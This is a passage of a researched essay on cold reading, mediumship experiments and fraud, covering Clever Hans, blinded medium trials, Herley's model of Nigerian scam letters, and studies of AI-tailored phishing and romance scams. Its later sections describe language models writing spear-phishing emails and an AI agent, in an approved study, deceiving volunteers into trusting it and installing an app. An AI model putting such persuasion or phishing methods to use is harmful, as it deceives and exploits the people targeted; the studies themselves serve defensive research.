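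| "It's her legs, or her chest. She isn't what she was." Ruth says it's more her memory. | Common complaints of old age. | Her mother is alive and losing her memory. | "Legs" and "chest" dropped. |
| "She's there and she isn't. And you carry it by yourself." Ruth says her brother is in Canada and just phones. | Ruth came alone. | A brother, where he lives, and some resentment. | Kept. |
| "I'm also seeing a bill that you put off in the spring." Ruth shakes her head. | Most people put off a bill now and then. | Nothing he can use. | Dropped, but it put some time between Ruth's remark and its return. |
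| "There are two people with water between them. One does the work and the other has opinions." Ruth laughs and asks how he could know that. | What she said two lines earlier. | Her brother interferes. | Her fact returned as new, with one fresh guess added. |
| "You've decided that she needs a care home. You want to hear that it isn't a betrayal." Ruth cries and says yes. | Everything so far. | She has made up her mind and feels guilty. | Kept. |

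The reader made ten guesses and dropped five of them. Ruth supplied her father's death, her mother's memory loss and her brother in Canada. If she tells a friend about the reading, she may say the reader knew about all three.

The reader inferred the care home by combining a decision at home, a mother losing her memory, a brother who is no help and Ruth's tears. He also told her what she wanted to hear, which Hyman calls the golden rule of reading. Here it supports a choice she had already made, but the same sentence would be a sales technique if he owned a share in the care home.

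### What recordings show

Invented dialogues run more smoothly than real sittings, in which the reader jumps between subjects and waits much longer before repeating a fact back to the sitter. The sociologist Robin Wooffitt has studied real sittings using conversation analysis, which examines recorded talk turn by turn to see what each remark does. *Some Properties of the Interactional Organisation of Displays of Paranormal Cognition* (Wooffitt, 2000) describes a recurring sequence in sittings with mediums, clairvoyants and tarot readers. The psychic offers some information without saying where it comes from, the sitter accepts it, sometimes with a single word, and the psychic then attributes it to a paranormal source.

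This order protects the psychic because the spirit gets the credit only after the sitter has agreed, so a rejected statement need never count as the spirit's mistake. The order does not prove that the psychic is cheating, since an honest medium who was unsure of a message might also check it before naming the source. Wooffitt's later book on such conversations explicitly takes no side on whether the powers are real.

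Hyman's manual transcribes a call to the London psychic Christian Dion that shows how a reader gets facts from the sitter. Dion read tarot cards on the radio, and a woman named Karen rang him in October 1987. He began with property and changes to her career, and she agreed that she had been thinking about a career change. He asked who had been trying to talk her out of it, and she said somebody in the family. After some remarks about travel, he asked whether she had discussed going abroad, and she said she was planning to go away quite soon. He asked whether she meant abroad and whether it was for her career, and she said yes to both. He then told her that she would regret it at sixty if she didn't go.

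Dion chose the topics, but Karen told him about the reluctant relative and the imminent trip, mostly in answer to direct questions. He encouraged her to do what she was already planning. Roe and Roxburgh report that Hyman analysed 18 hours of Dion's readings and found that he cycled through the same few topics, including romance, career, health, pregnancy and a move, always overseas. Because the list was so short, he was likely to reach a topic that mattered to the caller, and her answers showed him which one it was.

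Mason, in *Psychics and the 'other side'*, also found that the facts specific to the sitters came from the sitters themselves, not from the psychics, in a large collection of televised readings. Producers choose which parts of a session to broadcast, so television is a poor guide to how often psychics are right. But if producers prefer impressive moments, it is significant that the sitters supplied the details even in the broadcast readings.

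In *‘That proves my point’* (2018), Enoksen and Dickerson studied how British and American mediums on television responded when a sitter rejected a statement. They found three ways the mediums turned the denial into proof. The medium may say that the sitter can't know yet, for instance because the event lies in the future. The medium may claim to have misheard, which implies that there was a voice to mishear. Or the medium may say that the statement reveals a truth someone had hidden from the sitter. All three depend on the idea that the medium has a source of knowledge the sitter lacks, which the set-up has already encouraged her to accept.

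A denial also helps the reader, because he learns which guess to abandon. Recordings can show this happening, but only an experiment that withholds the sitter's reactions can show how well the same reader would have done without them.

### Readers who believe in their gift

Many readers are sincere. Performers call them "shut-eyes", and Hyman was one for a time. He began reading palms in his teens to add to his income from magic shows. He did not believe in palmistry, but knew he had to act as if he did. The books he used made specific claims, such as that a break one third of the way along the head line meant a serious condition of the head or brain at about age 30. To his surprise, clients often confirmed such statements, and after a few years he was a firm believer.

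Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist whom Hyman respected, then suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their lines were supposed to mean. Hyman did this with a few people, and the readings were as successful as ever. He was a journalism student at the time and changed to psychology to find out why.

The test was informal, since Hyman knew which readings were false, tried only a few, and relied on the clients' satisfaction. It was still a good test of palmistry, because if the lines had contributed to his success, reversing their meaning should have made the readings worse. Clients might instead have found a way to make either version fit, as Garfinkel's students did with random answers. Or Hyman might have been adjusting to their reactions without realising it, so that his starting point hardly mattered. The test can't separate these two explanations, because he could see his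 clients and hold their hands in both kinds of reading.

A sincere reader can learn cold reading without being taught. She says many things, and some of them make clients nod, talk or come back. She says more of these and fewer of the others, and credits the cards with the improvement. Hyman calls this a vicious circle, because satisfied clients strengthen the reader's belief and a confident reader is more convincing. If she learns only from clients' satisfaction, she learns what they accept, which is not always what is true, and she could become very skilled without ever discovering that the cards were irrelevant.

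This account is plausible, but it rests largely on recollection. Connelly, Vernon and Cane, in *Exploring Cognitive Processes Used by Mediums During Alleged Communication with the Deceased*, interviewed 19 teachers of Spiritualist mediumship. The teachers talked about memory, focusing attention, shutting out distractions, and doing several things at once. A cold reader needs the same abilities to keep one remark in mind while talking about something else. But the interviews show only how mediums describe their work, and mediums who follow cues without noticing would not mention doing so.

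Clients may go on believing in a reading even when the reader doesn't. Hyman once gave readings to two women for a television programme and then explained how he had done it. They accepted that he had picked up clues and made educated guesses, but insisted that this could not fully explain his accuracy. A sincere reader, who has no trick to explain, will rarely hear a client express doubt.

A shut-eye does not intend to deceive anyone, but a client who changes jobs because of a card reading is still misled, like the customer who believed the click program's false stock notice.

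### Does the reader build a model of the sitter?

Whether a skilled reader builds an individual model of the sitter during a session depends partly on how much the reader must know about her for it to count as one.

The first reason to think the reader builds a model of the sitter is memory. In the invented dialogue, the reader learned about Ruth's brother, talked about a bill and then came back to the brother. Someone who responded only to the latest expression on her face could not have done that. The guess about the care home is stronger evidence, because it combined several facts into a conclusion about what she wanted. Hyman likewise describes a skilled reader as forming tentative hypotheses about the client's problem, testing them and revising them. His manual compares the reader to a ghost writer who turns what the client reveals into a story about her present worries, their causes,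 what stands in her way and what comes next.

Returning a fact also seems to require theory of mind, because the reader must judge whether the sitter remembers mentioning her brother. If she does, the trick fails.

The case against starts from how little a reader needs to know. A rule such as "wait a few minutes and use different words" could replace any judgement about Ruth's memory, much as "people look for things where they last saw them" answers the question about Sally's marble. If someone has prepared the branches in advance, forking doesn't require the reader to understand the sitter either, because at each fork he needs to know only whether she reacted well or badly. Hyman has likened the process to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by his questioners. He also said he could probably write a computer program to do what Dion did,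 and the Italian edition of his manual has an appendix describing a cold reading program by Giacomo De Carlo.

A reading doesn't have to be accurate to succeed, either. Hyman describes a 1955 experiment in which two experienced psychologists wrote a personality sketch for each of 44 students, based on the students' results on a standard personality test. Norman Sundberg then showed each student the real sketch and a fake one that would fit almost anyone. Twenty-six of the 44 thought the fake described them better. That is too close to half to show a preference for fakes, but the psychologists' knowledge of each student evidently gave their sketches no advantage. If sitters can't tell a sketch of themselves from one that fits almost anyone, a reader has little reason to tailor a reading to them.

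Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an individual model. When a reader has followed the branches from home to mother to memory loss, his position on the tree records what Ruth has told him. If a shop's list of one customer's purchases is an individual model, so is this record, although a very thin one. On that interpretation, only a reader who forgot each reaction as soon as he had used it would have no individual model.

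To test whether the reader has learned anything about Ruth that he could use without watching her, one could send him out of the room after the session and ask him to predict her answers to questions that never came up, such as whether she will tell her brother before she signs the papers. Another reader, who knew only her age, appearance and reason for coming, would try to predict the same answers. If the first reader did better, he had learned something about her that he could still use in a letter the next day. Otherwise, he had probably only been following cues.

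## What happens when the performer cannot see the reactions

Researchers can test how much a performer depends on a target's reactions by hiding the reactions and seeing how well the same performer does without them. Psychologists in Berlin did this in 1904 with Clever Hans, the horse to which Hyman compared cold readers.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, and answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes. Strangers could get correct answers when von Osten was away, which made a secret signal between the two unlikely. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then organised a longer investigation, and *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran for it.

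Pfungst first asked the horse, Hans, questions that nobody present knew the answer to. He showed Hans number cards that no person could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, against 29 of 31 when the questioners knew both numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference.

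Pfungst then used large blinders to hide the questioner from Hans. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. He strained to get the questioner back in sight, and when anyone tried to tie him he raved and tore at the lines, which he had never done before. Earlier trials with smaller blinders were less clear because Hans could sometimes see round the edge. Pfungst set aside 39 of those 108 trials as doubtful. If he had counted them as trials with the questioner hidden, Hans's score for hidden trials would have been about 53%, and it would have looked as if he didn't need to see the questioner.

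Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, and Hans stopped. Questioners did not know they were doing this, and onlookers missed it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. If he stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping without being asked anything.

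The questioner did all the arithmetic. Hans, a horse, only had to start tapping when the person leaned and stop when the person's head jerked, and his questioners had rewarded correct answers with bread, carrots and sugar. These rules worked for sums, dates and music alike, so he seemed to understand whatever the questioner understood. He didn't need to know what a question meant, or that the questioner had beliefs.

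### People who read small movements

Pfungst next took the horse's place. He asked 25 people to think of a number while he tapped with his hand, and all but two made the same kind of head movement when he reached their number. In another series, 12 people each thought of one idea from a short list, such as "up", "left" or "yes". Pfungst guessed correctly in 73% of 350 trials. Blind guessing among four to six ideas would have given at most 25%.

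Pfungst could also change the signals people gave him. He told one man to think of "left" or "right", and responded each time by moving his arm up for "left" and down for "right". After seven trials, the man's eyes moved up when he thought of "left" and down when he thought of "right". The people in these trials thought the arm movements were a whim and did not notice that their own movements had changed. Pfungst then used the method on words that have no natural gesture. One woman thought of the German words for ibis, panther, plover and pumpkin, and he picked the right one in 15 of 20 trials. A performer who watches reactions can therefore train the target to give clearer ones without the target knowing.

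Stage performers have used similar cues since the 1870s, when the American neurologist George Beard named the practice muscle reading. A spectator hides an object and concentrates on its location while one of them holds the other's wrist. The spectator's slight involuntary pushes and resistance guide the performer to the object. The mentalist Kreskin compared the trick to the children's game in which players call out "hot" or "cold". Some performers can do this without touch, by watching the people in the room.

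### What a reader should have left

Hans's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when he could not see the questioner. A cold reader should lose less, because a reader can deliver stock statements without seeing the sitter. Many of those statements should still fit her, but they should fit other people just as well.

A sitter who rates only her own reading can't show how well a performer does without seeing reactions. In the early 2000s Gary Schwartz, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, reported experiments with mediums. In the second part of a reading, the sitter answered "yes" or "no" to the medium's questions, and she later rated 82% of the statements as definitely correct. Wiseman and O'Keeffe (2001) objected that the sitter was judging statements she knew were meant for her, and that the comparison group was unsuitable. Hyman thought the readings closely resembled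 those of ordinary cold readers. Schwartz replied that his research had begun with double-blind experiments. The Skeptic's Dictionary answered that he had described one of these early experiments as not very rigorous.

### Mediums in another room

O'Keeffe and Wiseman then ran their own test, designed to avoid the faults of earlier work, and reported it in *Testing alleged mediumship* (2005). Five professional mediums each gave a one-hour reading for each of five sitters, 25 readings in all. Medium and sitter never met, and during the reading the sitter listened to music in a separate room and did not hear the medium. The experimenters split the transcripts into 1,169 statements, and every sitter rated all of them without knowing which were hers. Each sitter had one reading a day for five days, so a remark about the day of the week could not reveal whose reading it was.

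Sitters did not rate their own readings higher than those meant for others, as they should have if the mediums had any information about them. Chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the mediums about 63% of the time. *Testing mediums* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that, with one exception, statements from a reading tended to seem less apt to the intended sitter than to the others. Some statements scored well with everybody, including "Yes, a relative. Is it a man?" No sitter was there to answer that question, but in a face-to-face reading it might have drawn out a name.

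This is the expected result if the specific parts of a reading come from the sitter. But with only five sitters, the test could have missed a small effect, and rating more than a thousand statements must have been tedious enough to blur the differences.

### Studies that report success

Other researchers have found above-chance accuracy in studies where the medium also gets no reaction from the sitter. These studies usually use a proxy, a researcher who talks to the medium on the sitter's behalf and knows nothing about the sitter or the dead person except perhaps a first name. Later the sitter receives the reading meant for her and at least one decoy meant for someone else.

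In a 2007 study by Julie Beischel and Schwartz, eight mediums gave 16 readings by telephone. Sitters gave their own readings a mean score of 3.56 and the decoys 1.94, and picked their own out of two 81% of the time (13 of 16). *Anomalous information reception by research mediums under blinded conditions II* (Beischel, Boccuzzi and colleagues, 2015) repeated the work with 20 mediums and 86 readings. The mediums, the experimenters and the sitters who did the rating were all blind. Fifty-eight sitters chose between a reading and a decoy, and their choices beat chance (p = .01). That corresponds to about 38 or 39 correct choices, compared with 29 expected from guessing. The sitters also gave their own readings higher overall scores, by a little more than half a standard deviation.

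Beischel and colleagues argue that their conditions ruled out cold reading, biased rating, cues from the experimenter and fraud. They conclude that a "non-local source", meaning one beyond the ordinary senses, is the most likely explanation. In *Testing Telepathy in the Medium/Proxy-Sitter Dyad* (2015), the parapsychologists Rock and Storm accept that such studies have produced significant results but point out that the studies can't identify where the information comes from.

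Two meta-analyses disagree. Sarraf and colleagues combined 18 experiments from 2001 to 2019 and found accuracy 0.18 above chance, on a scale where choosing at random between two readings gives 0.5. The result held up under two checks for publication bias, the tendency of successful studies to get published more often than failures. *A Meta-Analysis of Anomalous Information Reception by Mediums* (Rock, Thorsteinsson and colleagues, 2021) covered only the smaller set of studies in which sitters had to choose a reading, and its result was negative. Adam Rock also co-authored the 2015 study, so hostility to the idea probably doesn't explain the negative result.

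### The dispute over the positive results

*Madness in the Method* (2015) concludes that Beischel and Schwartz misapplied their statistics in the 2007 study. It also faults them for researcher degrees of freedom, the choices about what to measure and analyse that researchers can make after seeing the data. The sitters scored their readings in several ways, and the critique lists the item-by-item ratings as untested. If researchers collect four measures and test two, a reader can't tell how much the reported results owe to luck. The 2015 study did test item scores, and they favoured the intended readings too.

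Contributors to *Mediumship*, a thread on the sceptical forum Metabunk, raised further objections to the 2015 paper. In one experiment, sitters scored each item from 0 to 5, and an item counted as accurate even if it needed a little interpretation or symbolism to fit. Items marked "don't know" were left out of the calculation. Only 31 of the 40 readings produced usable data, and the contributors found no explanation for the other nine.

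These objections are weaker than they look. Generous scoring makes a reading seem more accurate, but a blind sitter is equally generous to the decoy, so the gap between the two scores should not grow. Sitters who did not reply because nothing fitted could not have favoured the real readings either, as long as they didn't know which readings were real. The missing data would matter more if someone who knew had decided which data were usable. One contributor, who thought little of mediums, admitted having no explanation for the gap.

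The information that mediums do receive is a likelier weak point. A first name usually indicates a dead person's sex and often hints at age and background. If the name is old-fashioned, a medium can describe an elderly person with a bad heart, which will fit the right sitter better than one who has lost a teenager. The decoys have to match the real readings closely to remove this advantage. Kelly and Arcangel published two experiments in 2011. In the first, mediums had only the sitter's first name and birthday, and two of 12 sitters picked their own reading out of four, when guessing would have given three. The second gave a significant result. Its decoys matched the real readings for sex and age, but the mediums worked from photographs of the dead, and a face and clothes suggest more than sex and age.

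Eight papers published between 2005 and 2022 reported experiments in which mediums, experimenters and sitters were all blind. In every experiment that succeeded, the medium had the dead person's first name or photograph. The three experiments in which the medium had no information about the dead person all failed. A Brazilian study by Freire and colleagues does not fit this pattern, because its mediums had names and a photograph and still did no better than chance.

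Researchers sympathetic to mediums explain the failures differently. Beischel, quoted in the Psi Encyclopedia, says a fair test must suit the way mediums work as well as blind everyone involved. Some mediums say they need a name to make contact. On this view, O'Keeffe and Wiseman's test was too austere, and they should have chosen mediums who had already performed well and sitters who badly wanted to hear from someone. Choosing proven mediums is reasonable, just as a test of whether humans can run a four-minute mile should use fast runners. But a name that helps a medium make contact also helps a guesser guess. Researchers could separate the two by giving some mediums a false name that suggests the wrong generation. If the readings then fitted the false name, the mediums would have been drawing on the name rather than making contact.

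Either way, the disputed effects are modest. Even in the 2015 study, about a third of sitters preferred a stranger's reading to their own.

### What blinding takes away besides feedback

Feedback explains at most part of the difference between blinded results and the enthusiasm of clients who meet a psychic in person. Putting the sitter in a separate room hides her age, clothes and voice as well as her nods, and a reader uses those cues before she reacts to any guess. A blind sitter also doesn't know that the reading is about her. In Snyder's experiment, people thought the same horoscope fitted them better when they believed he had worked it out from their own birth date.

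The tests also measure accuracy, which a psychic may not need. A client can pay, come back or quit her job because of a reading that would fit her neighbour equally well. O'Keeffe and Wiseman found that their mediums had no detectable information about particular sitters, but this doesn't show how moved those sitters would have been to hear the same words from a sympathetic person face to face.

Few researchers have compared the same reader with and without a sitter's reactions. Beischel and colleagues came close, according to passages quoted in *Mediumship*. Their mediums first read blind, then spent 20 minutes with a sitter whom they could ask yes-or-no questions. The second phase scored an average of 4.20 on a scale that runs to 6, which was not significantly different from the first (p = .08). The researchers take this as a hint that the information in the blind phase had a non-local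 source, since the sitter's answers added so little.

The result counts somewhat against the idea that these mediums were skilled cold readers, who should have done much better once someone answered them. But with a p-value of .08, there may have been a real gain that the test was too small to detect. The mediums didn't have to ask any questions, and because the blind phase always came first, they may have used their best material before they could ask any. Pfungst avoided this ordering problem by alternating his trials.

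A better experiment would have a reader work with one sitter over a video link, watching her throughout. He would then repeat the same reading word for word to a second sitter of the same age and sex, who would wrongly believe that he could see her too. Both would say how well the reading fitted, how much they would pay and whether they would follow the advice. Since both women would hear the same words in the same voice and believe the reading was personal, the difference in their answers, over enough pairs, would measure how much the reactions had contributed.

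## Scripts and templates in fraud and phishing

A fraudster who emails strangers can't see their reactions, like a medium whose sitter is in another room. But he can write to a million people at almost no cost, and he needs only a few of them to find that the message fits. Once someone answers, he can use their replies as feedback and switch from the template to a script.

### Why an implausible letter can pay

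The best-known fraud template is the "Nigerian" letter, also called the 419 letter after an article of the Nigerian criminal code. A supposed lawyer offers the reader a share of a fortune in return for help in moving it abroad, then persuades anyone who answers to send money in advance (Cognition and Culture, *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*). Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, reports that 51% of the letters on a website that catalogues them mentioned Nigeria, and another 34% some other West African country. This is odd, because many readers already associated Nigeria with this fraud, and the scammers could just as easily have set the story elsewhere.

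Herley's explanation is that an implausible story saves the fraudster work. Sending the letter takes almost no effort, but each person who replies needs individual emails and sometimes phone calls. Most people who reply to a believable letter will later see through the story or refuse to pay, and the work spent on them is wasted. A story that most readers find laughable puts off the sceptical ones before the fraudster spends time on them.

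Herley treats the choice of whom to pursue as a classification problem. Out of N people, M are viable, which means that pursuing them brings in money. The density of viable people, d, is M divided by N. The fraudster makes a net gain of G from each viable person he pursues and loses C, the cost of the attempt, on each of the others. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people he pursues, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of everyone else he pursues. His expected return is:

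N × [d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C]

The first term is the profit from victims, and the second is the labour wasted on everyone else.

In an invented example, a fraudster sends two letters, each to a million people, 100 of whom are viable targets. Each reply costs him $20 in labour, and each victim pays him $2,000.

| | Plausible letter | Implausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 300 |
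| Victims among them | 80 | 60 |
| Money from victims | $160,000 | $120,000 |
| Labour | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| Result | Loss of $40,000 | Profit of $114,000 |

In Herley's terms, d is 1 in 10,000, C is $20, and G, the gain after subtracting the cost of the attempt, is $1,980. The implausible letter lowers tp from 80% to 60% and fp from about 1% to 0.024%. The fraudster loses a quarter of his victims but avoids nearly 98% of the people who would have wasted his time.

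Herley also calculates that pursuing everyone in a group is profitable only if the share of viable people in it exceeds C ÷ (G + C), which is 1% here. Among people who answered the plausible letter, 0.8% were victims, so pursuing them all loses money. Pursuing everyone who answered the implausible letter is profitable because 20% of them were victims.

The argument depends on the price of labour. Herley notes that when an attack costs nothing, the attacker has no reason to hold back. In the example, the plausible letter earns more once a reply costs less than about $4.12 to handle. If a chatbot handled replies for 50 cents each, the plausible letter would make $155,000 and the implausible one $119,850. Cheap automation could therefore lead fraudsters to send more believable letters, even if the programs wrote no better than they do.

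Herley assumes that the fraudster finds the right balance by analysis or, more likely, by trial and error. But the rarer the victims, the harder it is to learn from them, since telling viable people from the rest requires many examples of both. Mistakes can also greatly reduce profit. In one of Herley's calculations, an attacker believes he can tell viable people from non-viable ones 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. He also overestimates the density of victims tenfold and the ratio of gain to cost fivefold. Because of these errors, he earns nearly 7,000 times less than he expected. Herley concludes that people who waste fraudsters' time with fake replies may do more good than they seem to, because each fake reply lowers the density of real victims.

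Herley's argument shows that an implausible letter can be profitable, but it does not establish that fraudsters mention Nigeria for this reason, because he did not compare letters in an experiment. They may copy letters that have made money before.

His description of the ideal target as the most gullible person is also open to question. A reply by the security blogger flyingpenguin, also titled *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites research by the linguist Ottenheimer, who found that the victims were mostly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. But Wood, Liu and colleagues, who studied responses to mass-marketing scams, found that people with less education were at greater risk, as were people who saw large benefits in the offer. The persuasion techniques in the letters made no difference.

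The two findings may describe different people, because a victim of the Nigerian letter must have money to send, and Herley's definition of "viable" includes that. His argument also holds even if victims are intelligent, as long as someone who answers an absurd letter is more likely to pay in the end than someone who answers a sensible one. A lonely or indebted doctor could meet that condition.

The fraudster finds these people without modelling anyone individually, because they identify themselves by answering, as members of Rowland's audience did when he called out a common name.

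### Generic and tailored phishing emails

A phisher can also research the recipient and tailor the message to them, which is called spear phishing. It is the written equivalent of a hot reading. Researchers measure how much this background research helps by sending people harmless imitation phishing emails and counting how many click the link.

Many of the earlier large trials used templates. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month trial in which a company sent each of 14,733 employees eight test emails written for the organisation as a whole. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compares human-written and AI-written emails, tested on about 9,000 university employees.

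*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested four kinds of email on 112 people. Between 19% and 28% clicked on a generic email, and 30% to 44% on one written by the language model GPT-4. Emails based on a set of psychological rules called the V-Triad did best, at 69% to 79%, and emails that combined the rules with GPT-4 got 43% to 81%. Participants often gave contradictory reasons for clicking or not clicking, and a feature that put one person off could draw another in, so no single template would suit both.

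Three studies published in 2026 compare emails with more and less personal detail.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". One group got ordinary phishing emails, another got emails written by human experts, and a third got emails from an AI tool that searched the web for information about each person and tailored each email to them. A fourth group got emails that the tool produced with a person's help.

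Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial within a German university's security training, sending one email to each of 7,741 employees. Their program looked up each email address on the web, summarised what it found as a profile, and wrote a message from a suitable invented sender, such as a conference organiser. For comparison, a researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, and other employees received one of two generic messages.

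In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers eight AI-written emails each in a survey, rather than sending them to the workers' inboxes. They told the workers that the emails were simulated phishing and asked what they would do. The least personal emails mentioned only the participant's workplace. The most personal ones added the participant's name, job title, duties, a colleague and a shared project.

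| Trial | What the researchers counted | Least personal | Tailored by AI | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, 101 people | 12% | 54%; 56% with human help | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicks, 7,741 people | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Francia and colleagues | Stated intention to click, 180 people | 31.9% | 43.0% | Not tested |

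Tailoring raised the rate in all three, but the size of the increase is less certain than the table suggests. Heiding and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group, so their 12% was about three people. The participants had agreed to receive targeted emails and may have been more willing to open one than someone at work would be. The generic emails were ordinary scams, which probably differed from the tailored ones in quality as well as in personal detail.

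The German trial has a different weakness. Czybik and colleagues could tailor emails only to people about whom some information was public, so most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who may treat email differently. But the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, in six groups of about 100. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged just under 6%. Compared with that average, AI tailoring multiplied the click rate by somewhat less than two, rather than by almost three as in the headline comparison.

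The handwritten emails in this trial got more than twice as many clicks as the program's. The researcher who wrote them spent five minutes on research and two on writing for each person. The researcher and the program had the same public information and used the same invented senders, so facts about the recipient can't explain the gap. Feedback can't either, because each recipient got a single email and neither the researcher nor the program saw any reaction before sending it. The researcher, a specialist in phishing, probably had a better general model of people, and of what academics respond to in particular.

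This result comes from one writer and 100 recipients. Czybik and colleagues also ran freely available models on their own computers and didn't search for the best one. In Heiding and colleagues' small trial, commercial models did as well as the human experts. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies.

More information about the recipient did not always make tailored emails more effective. In the German trial, 12.7% of people with little public information and 12.1% of those with a medium amount clicked on the tailored email, but only 6.3% of those with the most did. This may be because the program reused less of its profile in emails to this last group, though the difference was tiny. People with a large public presence may also receive many invitations from strangers and have learned to ignore them. They clicked slightly less on generic emails too, but that difference could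 easily be chance.

About a third of the comments that Francia and colleagues' participants made on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, though the participant never wrote any. Others referred to departments that did not exist, or came by email when a colleague would have phoned or used office chat. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of AI-written emails based on people's social media posts, similarly reports weak personalisation in seven of the ten emails that participants found most suspicious and in only two of the ten they found least suspicious.

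A psychic who mentions a uniform and guesses the wrong job can try a nurse, then a postman, as the client reacts. The writer of a phishing email can't adjust it to the reader's reactions, so any personal detail has to be right the first time. A generic pretext, such as a password reset or a staff survey, is less likely to be wrong for any given recipient.

### From the big store to the scam compound

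A con that unfolds over days or months lets the con artist correct his mistakes. In *The Big Con* (1940), the linguist David Maurer described how American con men split these cons into stages handled by different people. The roper found a traveller with money, the mark, and won his trust. He then introduced the mark to a partner, the inside man, who claimed to know a sure way to win on horse races or shares. The mark placed his money at a fake betting shop or broker's office full of accomplices, which con men called the big store. After winning a small sum, he felt confident enough to go home and fetch a large one, which he then lost.

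Today's romance-baiting scams have a similar structure, but the con artists mostly work by text message and never meet the mark. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, along with five victims, between 2022 and 2025. The 145 included 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking whom criminal syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers took notes instead of recording to protect the interviewees. They found people through charities and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the whole industry.

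Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers, for instance by pretending to have texted the wrong number, and pick out those worth pursuing. In the Line, they spend weeks or months becoming the target's friend or romantic partner, and gradually bring up their own success as investors. In the Sinker, senior staff steer the target to a fake investment platform. Early gains are small and the target can often withdraw them, which serves the same purpose as the mark's first win in the big store. The staff then press for larger sums, and invent fees or account problems when the target asks for the money back.

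Low-level workers carry out the first two stages and then hand the target over. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, these workers made up 87% of the staff. The paper's claim that 87% of scam labour consists of scripted conversational work is based on that division alone. Interviewees elsewhere did describe the same arrangement, and 127 of the 145 reported systematic handovers.

The work relies heavily on scripts. One trafficked worker from Malaysia said the bosses supplied the dialogue and "we just had to copy and paste". The playbooks cover how to answer objections and keep an invented character consistent, so someone with no experience can start quickly.

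Workers used the scripts with some knowledge of the target, unlike Garfinkel's random answers, which impressed students without any such knowledge. The same worker also had long training in how to provide "emotional value" and in a personality test. Another said that workers had to find out "key information" during the first few conversations, including the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue and labelled the person accordingly.

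Such a record is by any definition an explicit individual model. It resembles the hot reader's file, except that the target supplies the contents. It also helps to screen out poor targets, as Herley's implausible letter does. A greeting from a wrong number is believable and doesn't put sceptics off, so the syndicate has to filter people afterwards by asking questions and watching how they respond. According to the interviews, workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or don't warm to them. They do this early because most of the labour goes into the Line.

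After the filtering, scammers keep adapting the conversation to the victim's reactions. One victim refused for a long time to invest. The scammer agreed that caution was good, apologised for any discomfort, and asked for help with his own account instead. He then talked about the life the two of them would build together. Each of these moves may well have been in a playbook, since playbooks list answers to objections, but someone still had to recognise which objection the victim was making and remember what the two had already discussed.

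Language models now do some of this. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, improve the tone of messages, and draft replies after pasting in the conversation so far. Pasting it in gives the model everything the target has written, far more than any prepared list of replies could take into account. None of the insiders reported an operation in which AI ran the Line or the whole scam by itself. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

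### An AI partner for a week

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could do the work of the Line. They told volunteers from a university community that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was asked to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, using only text, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it afterwards.

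Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks, though they kept the friendship platonic. They began with light conversation and became more personal as the week went on. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app that the AI suggested and 18% installed the one that the human partner suggested. Participants also scored the AI higher on an overall measure of trust (p = .007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener". A few suspected that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise. When the AI forgot one participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted the explanation.

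The difference in installations was about ten people against four. All 22 people received both requests, so an exact test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many installed both apps. The researchers may be right that the AI's compliance rate was significantly higher, but the percentages alone do not establish it. Thirty-two people started the main study and ten dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to it.

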